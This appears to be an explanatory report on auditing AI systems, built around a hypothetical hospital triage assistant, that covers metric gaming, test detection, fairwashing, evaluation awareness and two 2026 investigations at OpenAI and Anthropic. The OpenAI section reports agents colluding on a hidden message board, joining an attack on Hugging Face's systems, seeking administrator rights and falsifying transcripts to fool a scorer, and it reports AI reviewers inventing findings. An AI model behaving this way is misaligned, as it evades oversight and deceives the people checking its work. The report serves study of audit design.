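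FlashProve is not ready for the triage assistant. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while a suggestion that includes the patient's record might use 2,000. It also doesn't support random word choice. Solberg points out that it checks only one token by default, and that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to deploy it.

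FlashProve also avoids rounding differences by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that in tests on two sets of text, this version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A vendor that normally serves the 16-bit model might therefore be unable to prove an honest reply. It would have to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor would have to test that version too.

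Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words, and has proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for the hospital's 100,000 suggestions would cost only $6,400 a year, though storing them all would take more than 10 terabytes. However, Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits only models whose weights are already public.

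Song's system checks random parts of the model's normal calculations, with a tolerance for rounding, and aims to keep the weights secret. For a very small model, a proof took roughly 100 times as long as the reply, so Song suggests proving about 1% of replies, which would roughly double the total computation. The operator would have to commit to all its records before learning which replies it had to prove. If it had used a cheaper model for 500 replies, the chance that none would be selected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. But at the default settings, an operator could cheat on just under half the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

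Proofs of inference cover the model's calculation, whereas an enclave can also attest to other software running inside it. If the vendor's filter changed the model's answer from "urgent" to "routine", a proof of the original answer would still be valid. The hospital could notice the change only if it received both answers.

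## How metrics and audit tests are gamed

Even if the tested model is the one in use, the vendor may have raised the assistant's score without improving the assistant. This can happen by accident, because the vendor selectively reported results, or because the system treats the auditor's cases differently from everyone else's.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

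In regressional Goodhart, choosing whatever scores best also selects for luck. Suppose a hospital tries ten vendors' assistants on 600 patients each, and all ten have a true error rate of 0.5%. Each should make about 3 errors, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of them makes no more than one error. The hospital would buy that assistant believing its error rate was 0.17% or lower. This can happen without any cheating, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

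Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship between a metric and a goal holds over the usual range but fails outside it. Among ordinary triage assistants, the ones that catch more urgent patients are probably safer. But an assistant could catch every urgent patient by rating everyone urgent, and then the sickest would wait with everyone else.

In causal Goodhart, the people relying on a metric make it unreliable by trying to change it directly. A hospital might notice that nurses override fewer suggestions in months when the assistant does well, and tell them to override less. Overrides would fall without the suggestions getting better, and the hospital could no longer rely on overrides as a warning sign.

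Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims games the metric. Suppose the vendor earns a bonus for keeping its error rate below 0.5%, and counts only errors that are found before it closes a case. Of 800 errors in 100,000 cases, 500 are in difficult cases and take more than a day to appear. By closing difficult cases after one day, the vendor cuts its reported rate from 0.8% to 0.3%.

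Optimizing a metric too far may be merely useless, or it may do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how likely the metric and the goal are to differ by a very large amount (the tail of the gap between them). When very large gaps are relatively likely, improving the metric further can set back the goal. For a medical AI system, a metric that is slightly wrong for many patients may therefore be a safer target than one that is disastrously wrong for a few.

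### Choosing what to report

A vendor can also improve a reported error rate without changing the assistant or the log, using only accurate numbers. Suppose the assistant made 800 errors in 100,000 suggestions over a year, a rate of 0.8%. In its best quarter it made 150 errors in 25,000 suggestions, so reporting only that quarter gives 0.6%. If the vendor counts a suggestion as an error only when it is at least two levels too low, 60 errors remain and the rate is 0.24%. Leaving out 5,000 patients with incomplete records, who account for 30 of those errors, lowers the rate to 0.15%. The assistant now appears to be well within its limit of 1 in 200 (0.5%).

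The vendor can also reasonably defend each choice. It might have updated the software just before that quarter, clinicians often disagree by one level, and incomplete records may be the hospital's fault. The auditor doesn't have to work out the vendor's motive, and can measure how much the result depends on each choice by reversing only that choice and recalculating the rate.

People may also disagree about what an honest count measures. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when the self-driving system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Observers often used these counts to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. But a company testing on quiet suburban roads tends to have fewer disengagements than one testing in central San Francisco, and some drivers take over sooner than others.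 A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, which would make the tests more dangerous.

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) cites a report on automated vehicles that separates leading measures, which are early proxies, from lagging measures, which are more precise but may come too late. Disengagements are a leading measure of danger on the road, and the company that reports them has considerable control over the count.

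### The best of many trials

An operator can game a metric by publishing only its best result. An auditor can't detect this by checking the published result, because that result is genuine. The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few providers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

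A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average, which could easily move it up several places.

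Real versions of a model differ, so a provider can gain more than this. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, although some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The size of the simulated gain is unclear because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

Some providers also had more opportunity to train for the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

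Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The Arena's organisers disputed the study's accuracy and replied that every provider was welcome to submit more models, and that one provider choosing to do so was not unfair to another. This answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but the published scores would still be too high if every provider picked its best result. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but they want the Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions a provider can test at once to, for example, three.

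An auditor of the triage assistant could similarly ask for a list of every test the vendor ran, including the ones it abandoned. The vendor keeps that list too, so the auditor would have to check that it is complete, for example by comparing it with the vendor's bills for computing time.

### Recognising the auditor

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that behaved differently during a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software used inputs such as steering wheel position, speed and barometric pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen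 oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The laboratory's measurements could be accurate and still fail to reveal this, because the test followed a fixed procedure that the software's inputs closely tracked. A week after the accusation, the agency told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

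The operator of a hosted system can see an auditor's queries without special sensors, because they arrive at its own servers. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company handled scams. Reuters (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. By the end, the staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

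Meta denies that this was misleading and points out that it deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. So the company removed some real scams, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair sample of the scams that remained. Similarly, if a triage vendor learned which 500 cases an auditor used every year and fixed only those, the assistant's audit score would rise dramatically even though it had improved only slightly for patients.

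### Misleading explanations

An operator can also misrepresent the reasons for a system's decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. One of their models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and had a fairness gap of 0.13 between men and women. They then used a program to search for lists of if-then rules, favouring lists that were short, agreed with the model and had a small fairness gap. The list they chose agreed with the model for 90.8% of people, but its gap was only 0.058. A company could present this list as an explanation of its model, and an auditor who tried a few cases would usually find that the two agreed.

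It is even easier to mislead people about a single decision. The test covered 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose local comparison group showed a fairness gap. For every one of them, the program found rules that gave the same answer as the model and had no gap within that group.

An auditor can look for fairwashing in the cases where the explanation and the model disagree. About 92 in 1,000 cases would be of this kind, and they account for the whole difference between the model's fairness gap and the explanation's. If they mostly involve women whom the explanation's rules would accept and the model rejects, the explanation is hiding the model's unfairness to women. The rules also tended to match the model slightly less well for new people, so the auditor should test an explanation on cases that the company didn't use to produce it.

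*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns a customer away and gives a false reason. The paper proves that a user can't rely on a single explanation from a remote service, because it constructs one that hides the discriminatory features. A customer could learn more by comparing their case with those of people the bouncer let in. Similarly, an auditor can test the decisions instead of the stated reasons by submitting pairs of patient records that differ only in sex or age.

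### What theory offers auditors

A vendor can pass an audit with one model and later serve another that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions but can answer other questions differently. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a guarantee against this, called manipulation-proofness. The auditor must choose questions so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same fairness gap.

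For a simple model, a few answers can determine all the others. If the auditor knew that the assistant rated patients urgent whenever their heart rate exceeded some cut-off, and that there were 256 possible cut-offs, eight well-chosen questions would identify the cut-off. The vendor could not then change the assistant's answer for any other patient without breaking the rule. But a large modern model might give almost any answer for any patient, so its answers to 3,000 cases guarantee nothing about the rest. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that for models flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random.

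Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves for manipulation. Suppose a group contains 500 men and 500 women, and the audited model rates 150 of each as urgent. A vendor that wanted to favour men could later rate the other 350 men urgent and the 150 urgent women routine, which makes 500 useful changes. An auditor who has checked *B* patients can block at most *B* of these changes. With *N* useful changes and *s* people in the larger group, the fairness gap can still rise by at least

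(*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*

With 100 checks, that is (500 − 100) ÷ 500, or 0.8, even if the auditor chose the best possible 100 patients. With 400 checks, it is 0.2. These are worst cases, and a hospital would soon notice an assistant that almost never rated women urgent. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, the gap rose by less than the formula allows, and by less still as the auditor checked more people.

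A provider could also falsify answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that this can take very few changes. In a test with 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves the gap between the groups by 1/200, so two changes can hide a gap of 0.01. To detect this, the auditor can plant cases for which it already knows the service's normal answer, perhaps from earlier queries to the public product. But if only 2 of 400 answers are false, five planted cases have a 2.5% chance of including at least one of them.

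Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer a larger set, such as 2,000 cases, and commit to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by an encrypted method that conceals which ones it took. To hide the same gap across the whole set, the provider has to change at least ten answers. But it can't predict which 400 the auditor will take, and a random 400 might show a larger gap than the full set, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing has to change extra answers. Without those extra changes, the planted cases would be no more useful, because ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400.

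In calculations on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but it helped much less when one group was very small. The calculations assume the provider makes enough changes to pass with a given probability, though fewer might also be enough.

An auditor can also use information that the provider doesn't have. A 2025 study by Garcia Bourrée and others, described by Godinot and colleagues, found that an auditor who knows something about the right answers can detect manipulation, as long as the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. The hospital's diagnoses could serve this purpose. If the vendor changed some ratings to even out its results for men and women, a few of the changes would probably conflict with diagnoses the vendor had never seen. Verma and colleagues note that prior knowledge gives less protection if it is public. More access to the model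 can also help, as Goyal and colleagues found with swapped answers.

### Evaluation awareness

People designed Volkswagen's software to recognise tests, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and the concern is that a model will behave differently when it detects a test. Invented cases can reveal a test because they often look unlike real ones. An auditor's invented patients may have textbook symptoms and complete records, while a busy nurse's notes contain misspellings and missing readings. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues cited models' growing evaluation awareness as a reason to study manipulated audit evidence.

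Recognising that a case is artificial does no harm if the model still answers it in the usual way, so the auditor needs evidence that behaviour changes. One approach is to send 3,000 cases openly as a test and 3,000 comparable cases, written in the style of real notes, through the nurses' ordinary connection. If the assistant makes 8 errors in the open test and 25 in the disguised one, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

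The auditor would still have to rule out other causes, such as the vendor sending the two sets to different models or the disguised cases being harder. Similar error rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may have recognised both sets as tests.

Reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested might help, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer, and an agent may falsify its transcript, as some did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. A model might also underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, and the auditors in the 2025 sandbagging game usually misjudged whether a model was doing this.

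### Countermeasures and their costs

Unannounced tests are harder for both the operator and the model to recognise. The auditor can submit invented patients through the hospital's own account at random times, mixed in with real ones. However, an invented patient might take a real patient's place in the queue or end up in the hospital's statistics, so the hospital needs a way to identify and remove the invented patients without revealing to the vendor which ones they are. The contract should permit such tests in advance, without fixing their dates.

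Undisclosed metrics work best when the vendor understands the goal. Manheim compares them with exams, where students know the subject but not the questions. People tend to work out what the evaluator is measuring over time, so the auditor should change the metrics each time. Secrecy can also seem unfair, because the vendor can't object to a bad metric beforehand or be sure that the auditor didn't pick it after seeing the results.

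A partial solution is for the auditor to publish a list of 20 possible metrics, choose four at random before the period begins, and give the vendor a hash of the choice combined with a long random number. The vendor can later confirm that the auditor kept to that choice. If the hash didn't include the random number, the vendor could discover the choice at once by hashing all 4,845 possible combinations.

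Paired metrics make it harder to improve one figure at the expense of something else. An auditor can report the error rate alongside the share of cases the vendor closed within a day, and the number of missed urgent patients alongside the share of all patients rated urgent. A vendor that closed difficult cases early would improve its error rate but also raise the share of cases closed within a day. Pairing metrics requires more data, and the hospital may not know what to do when one figure improves and the other worsens. Manheim warns that extra metrics don't help if people can exploit all of them in the same way.

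Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only validating the vendor's choices. This stops the vendor from redefining an error after seeing the data, but it gives the same freedom to the auditor, who may know less about triage. The auditor's figures may also not be comparable with the vendor's earlier ones. To limit these problems, the auditor can write down each metric's definition, period and exclusions before seeing any results, and publish the vendor's figure next to its own.

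Manheim also suggests using a metric to set a standard instead of a value to maximise. If the standard were an error rate of at most 0.5%, a vendor would gain nothing from cutting its reported rate from 0.3% to 0.1%. But a vendor at 0.52% would still have a strong incentive to reclassify a few errors in every 10,000 cases.

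## What auditors learn on the operator's premises

Most ways of gaming a metric leave traces inside the company. Someone at the triage vendor knows which tests the company abandoned, which cases it closed early and how it used to define an error. An auditor who works on the vendor's premises has a chance of finding these traces, which an auditor who receives only finished files will probably never see.

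### Watching an engineer retrieve the data

Suppose the auditor asks the vendor for every suggestion from March. If the vendor emails a spreadsheet of 9,000 rows, the auditor can't tell what is missing. At the engineer's desk, the auditor can read the query before it runs, and might notice a condition that excludes requests that timed out. Without that condition, the query returns 9,240 rows. The 240 additional rows are for patients whose requests the assistant didn't answer in time, so the vendor's application showed the nurse its default level, "routine". The engineer may have left these out in good faith, thinking of a timeout as a network fault rather than a suggestion.

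The auditor should also confirm that the query runs on the live database, not an old copy, record the row count, and compute a hash of the file before anyone moves it, so that any later edit can be detected.

The engineer could still be showing the auditor a system prepared for the visit. To check this, the auditor can ask a colleague at the hospital to submit an invented patient whose notes contain a random number. If the number appears in the log on the engineer's screen a few seconds later, that is good evidence that the log belongs to the system the hospital uses. The auditor can then follow the request from the vendor's gateway to the model and back to the hospital, which financial auditors call a walkthrough. This can reveal which program assigns the sequence numbers, how long the application waits before it times out, and which teams keep their own records. But it covers only one request's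 route, so it could easily miss a rule that sends other requests to a cheaper model.

Internal dashboards show which problems the staff watch for. If the engineers chart timeouts but the monthly report to the hospital doesn't mention them, the auditor has a reason to ask why. The auditor can also have an engineer clear the dashboard's filters, widen the date range and open the formula behind a figure, which isn't possible with a screenshot.

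### Private interviews and records nobody offered

The auditor should interview staff one at a time, without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and ask several people some of the same questions. Staff may reveal more when asked a question such as "When did the assistant last surprise you?" than when asked to list all known faults. A support engineer might mention a spreadsheet of nurses' complaints that the product manager has never heard of.

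The auditor can then ask to see the spreadsheet within the hour. A remote auditor might wait a week for a written answer, and a manager and a lawyer may have edited it by then. The spreadsheet is also better evidence than the remark, because people misremember and protect their colleagues. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can't base a conclusion only on what staff say.

A vendor can answer every request truthfully and still keep an embarrassing record from an auditor who doesn't know it exists. Such records include incident tickets, chat messages between engineers and the results of abandoned tests. To find them, an auditor usually needs permission to look around, or at least to see a list of what the vendor stores.

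Some systems worth testing also cannot be reached from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, monitor their internal AI agents for misbehaviour with systems that a customer's queries would not reach. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week stay at each company in 2026. A METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and another worked with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to do the same at OpenAI. Both visits uncovered new vulnerabilities.

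### Bank examiners and servers in another building

US bank supervisors have worked this way for much longer. Their examiners pull a sample of loan files, grade each loan's risk themselves, and compare their grades with the bank's. They also read board minutes and internal audit reports and question managers. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round.

The supervisors also examine technology companies that process accounts and payments for many banks, using legal powers that AI auditors mostly lack. On these visits, examiners check who can change the software, who must approve changes, who can access customers' data, and whether the company has tested its backups. Client banks can receive the findings. A similar arrangement for the triage vendor would let one inspection serve all 40 of its hospitals.

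A visit to the vendor's office may bring the auditor no closer to the machines, which are probably in a cloud company's data centre. At the data centre, the auditor could see the locks, the cooling and the racks, but not which model the servers are running. To establish that, the auditor still needs a hash taken from a running server or another check for model substitution.

If the vendor rents its model from a supplier, the visit also provides no direct evidence about that supplier. Auditors of outsourced services often use the carve-out method, which means they exclude such a supplier's controls from their work and say so in their report. The hospital then needs a separate audit of the supplier, and has to check that that audit covers the same service and months.

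Advance notice weakens a visit because staff can prepare for it. An auditor who gives notice can reduce this problem by waiting until the day of the visit to choose which month to examine, which servers to check and whom to interview.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two investigations in 2026 tested these methods at AI companies. The shorter one followed the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

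In early July, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents should have been unable to contact one another, but roughly 1,200 of them came to share an improvised message board, and about 700 of those went on to join the attack. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
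4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's investigation.

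The investigators spent six days on the premises over three visits. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and several times received it. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many of the entries were fragments of files. Once the fragments were reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

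The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. One mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training might explain why so many of them acted on requests from strangers on the board, but the team couldn't pursue it because the agreement didn't cover the causes of the behaviour in training.

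### How the evidence improved between visits

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For that visit and the next, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. A set chosen this way is useful for learning how the attack worked, but not for estimating how many agents joined it, because the search may have favored agents that did.

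In their first report to OpenAI, the investigators asked how the company had constructed the data, and OpenAI invited them back to discuss this. Their second report pointed out that the data was still incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. This time, a much simpler search picked out every run of the hacking test that involved the two models, fell within the relevant dates, and mentioned the message board's location. An agent that read the board and refused to join the attack would appear in this set too.

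To check whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Most transcripts also had small gaps, so the investigators could see a little over 90% of the activity.

This tests completeness in the same way as checking the hospital's admissions against the vendor's log, but a sample of 100 gives a fairly rough answer. Even if all 100 messages had matched, the investigators could have been 95% confident only that the transcripts covered at least 97% of messages. As in the Facebook case, one company supplied both records, so a conversation that took place elsewhere might appear in neither. Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging files through other services, though their searches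 suggested that this was a small part of the total.

Agents may also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July they had obtained administrator rights that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators saw agents try to do this but did not see any succeed, and they think it unlikely that much had changed. If someone outside OpenAI had held a hash of the board from 13 July, it would have been possible to check for changes after that date without relying on the investigators' judgement.

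Return visits also let the team correct its own misunderstandings. "PHASEONE" appeared in many messages, and the investigators thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

### Records falsified by the agents

Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. They expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts, and falsified the entries so that it would conclude they had completed their tasks legitimately. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer to check the transcripts. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

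All the falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. But more extensive falsification would be harder to spot, and the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board, so the investigators can't rule out that there was more. They looked for cases of intermediate seriousness, which they would expect if agents had been working up to something larger, and found none.

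OpenAI attested that it had given the team unredacted transcripts, and the team noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. That assurance covers only OpenAI's handling of the records, not anything the agents did to them earlier. An auditor who watches an honest engineer export a log could therefore still receive false entries.

### AI agents as log reviewers

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average were 2 million, one person would need about 100 hours to read a single transcript and about 65 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often supervised further agents. OpenAI raised the agents' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the team used about $400,000 in free credits.

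The reviewing agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The team thinks a reasonable human researcher, given the same instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors.

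Other errors were harder to see because they affected the tone of an account rather than a number. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a different reviewer check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the board had approved it. The reviewers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

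Results also depended on how the investigators worded the task. A search with a narrow definition found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser definitions found about 50%.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer also created a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were the same model. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewers had lied to them, but say they might have missed it. A model from another company would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor or let the investigators run an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines.

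An auditor can plant errors to estimate how much an AI reviewer misses. Suppose the auditor falsifies entries in copies of 40 sound transcripts, mixes the copies in with the rest, and the reviewer finds 30 of the 40. Its detection rate is about 75%, so if it also found 96 genuine cases, it probably missed around 32. This works only if the planted cases are about as hard to find as the real ones. People should also check a random sample of the reviewer's findings for false alarms, and read the original record behind any example the report relies on.

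Despite these problems, AI let a team of three cover more material than they otherwise could have in the time. Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the longer investigation, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). While this work was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced separate, longer-term placements with employee-like access.

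No single log could answer METR's question, so the team combined several kinds of evidence. Passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list what it received (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI). They include:

- test scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- measures of computing capacity and of how efficiently the company used it
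- counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics fixed in advance

Anthropic kept especially sensitive subjects out of the interviews, and in a few cases it withheld relevant information.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate drew partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, that index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

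An outsider could not have calculated that figure. Infobae explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with one of its models, and that METR's was higher because it included models not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity is different from the company's progress. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project less than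 twice as fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. It put AI's share at about 80%, but was very uncertain. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The team didn't fully agree either, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

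The visit also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. The company's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low,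 but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What readers of the two reports can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

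Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to speed up, which would have increased the risk that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so a reader can't tell whether another competent team would have reached the same estimate from that evidence.

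OpenAI's redactions removed less of the evidence that mattered. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some numbers and background on how it had trained and used the main model. The public report still explains how the investigators selected and counted their data. Readers can also compare one of its dates with another organisation's account, since Hugging Face says it cut off the attackers on 13 July and the transcripts support this.

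| | OpenAI incident | Acceleration at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Six days over three visits | About 11 weeks |
| Subject | Seven questions about an 18-day period | Speed of progress over more than two years, and its causes |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | About 15 members of staff |
| Control over data | OpenAI selected and supplied it, and broadened it after criticism | Anthropic supplied it, apart from a few items it judged too sensitive |
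| What readers can check | Methods, most counts and a few dozen extracts | Main conclusions, the trend in test scores and descriptions of the missing evidence |

More time inside a company therefore didn't make the report easier for outsiders to check. METR learned a great deal at Anthropic, but the public has to trust METR's judgement for most of it. An auditor who sees both the full and the redacted text can at least tell readers whether the cuts matter. METR had already worked this way in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both versions of its draft.

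Critics could argue that the limits on the OpenAI investigation made it less than independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied all the data and the AI that analysed it, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigation would fall short of the top score on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale because OpenAI invited the investigators and they had no enforceable access rights. The investigators took no payment. But they say they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

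Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set an "excellent precedent" and that it is very valuable to bring in outside researchers early, while a company is still investigating. OpenAI twice extended their access after they had criticised the data, which is a good reason to trust their account of what the agents did within the agreed dates. The extensions are much less reassuring about OpenAI's own conduct, because the agreement didn't allow the investigators to examine whether the company's safeguards should have prevented the attack.

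## Combining live tests, site visits and logs

The investigators at OpenAI had to rely almost entirely on the company's own records. A hospital's auditor may be better placed, because the assistant is running, the hospital keeps its own records and the vendor may allow a visit. The order of the checks matters because the result of one often determines how to do the next, and because a vendor that expects a check can prepare for it.

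### A procedure in eight steps

1. Fix the claim and the metric. The auditor writes down what counts as an error, which requests count, the period and the pass mark. Brundage and colleagues call this pre-registration, as scientists do.
2. Secure the logs before announcing the sample. The vendor lodges a root, and only then does the auditor draw cases at random. The auditor should secure the client's records too, since a hospital in a dispute over fees might also have a reason to edit them.
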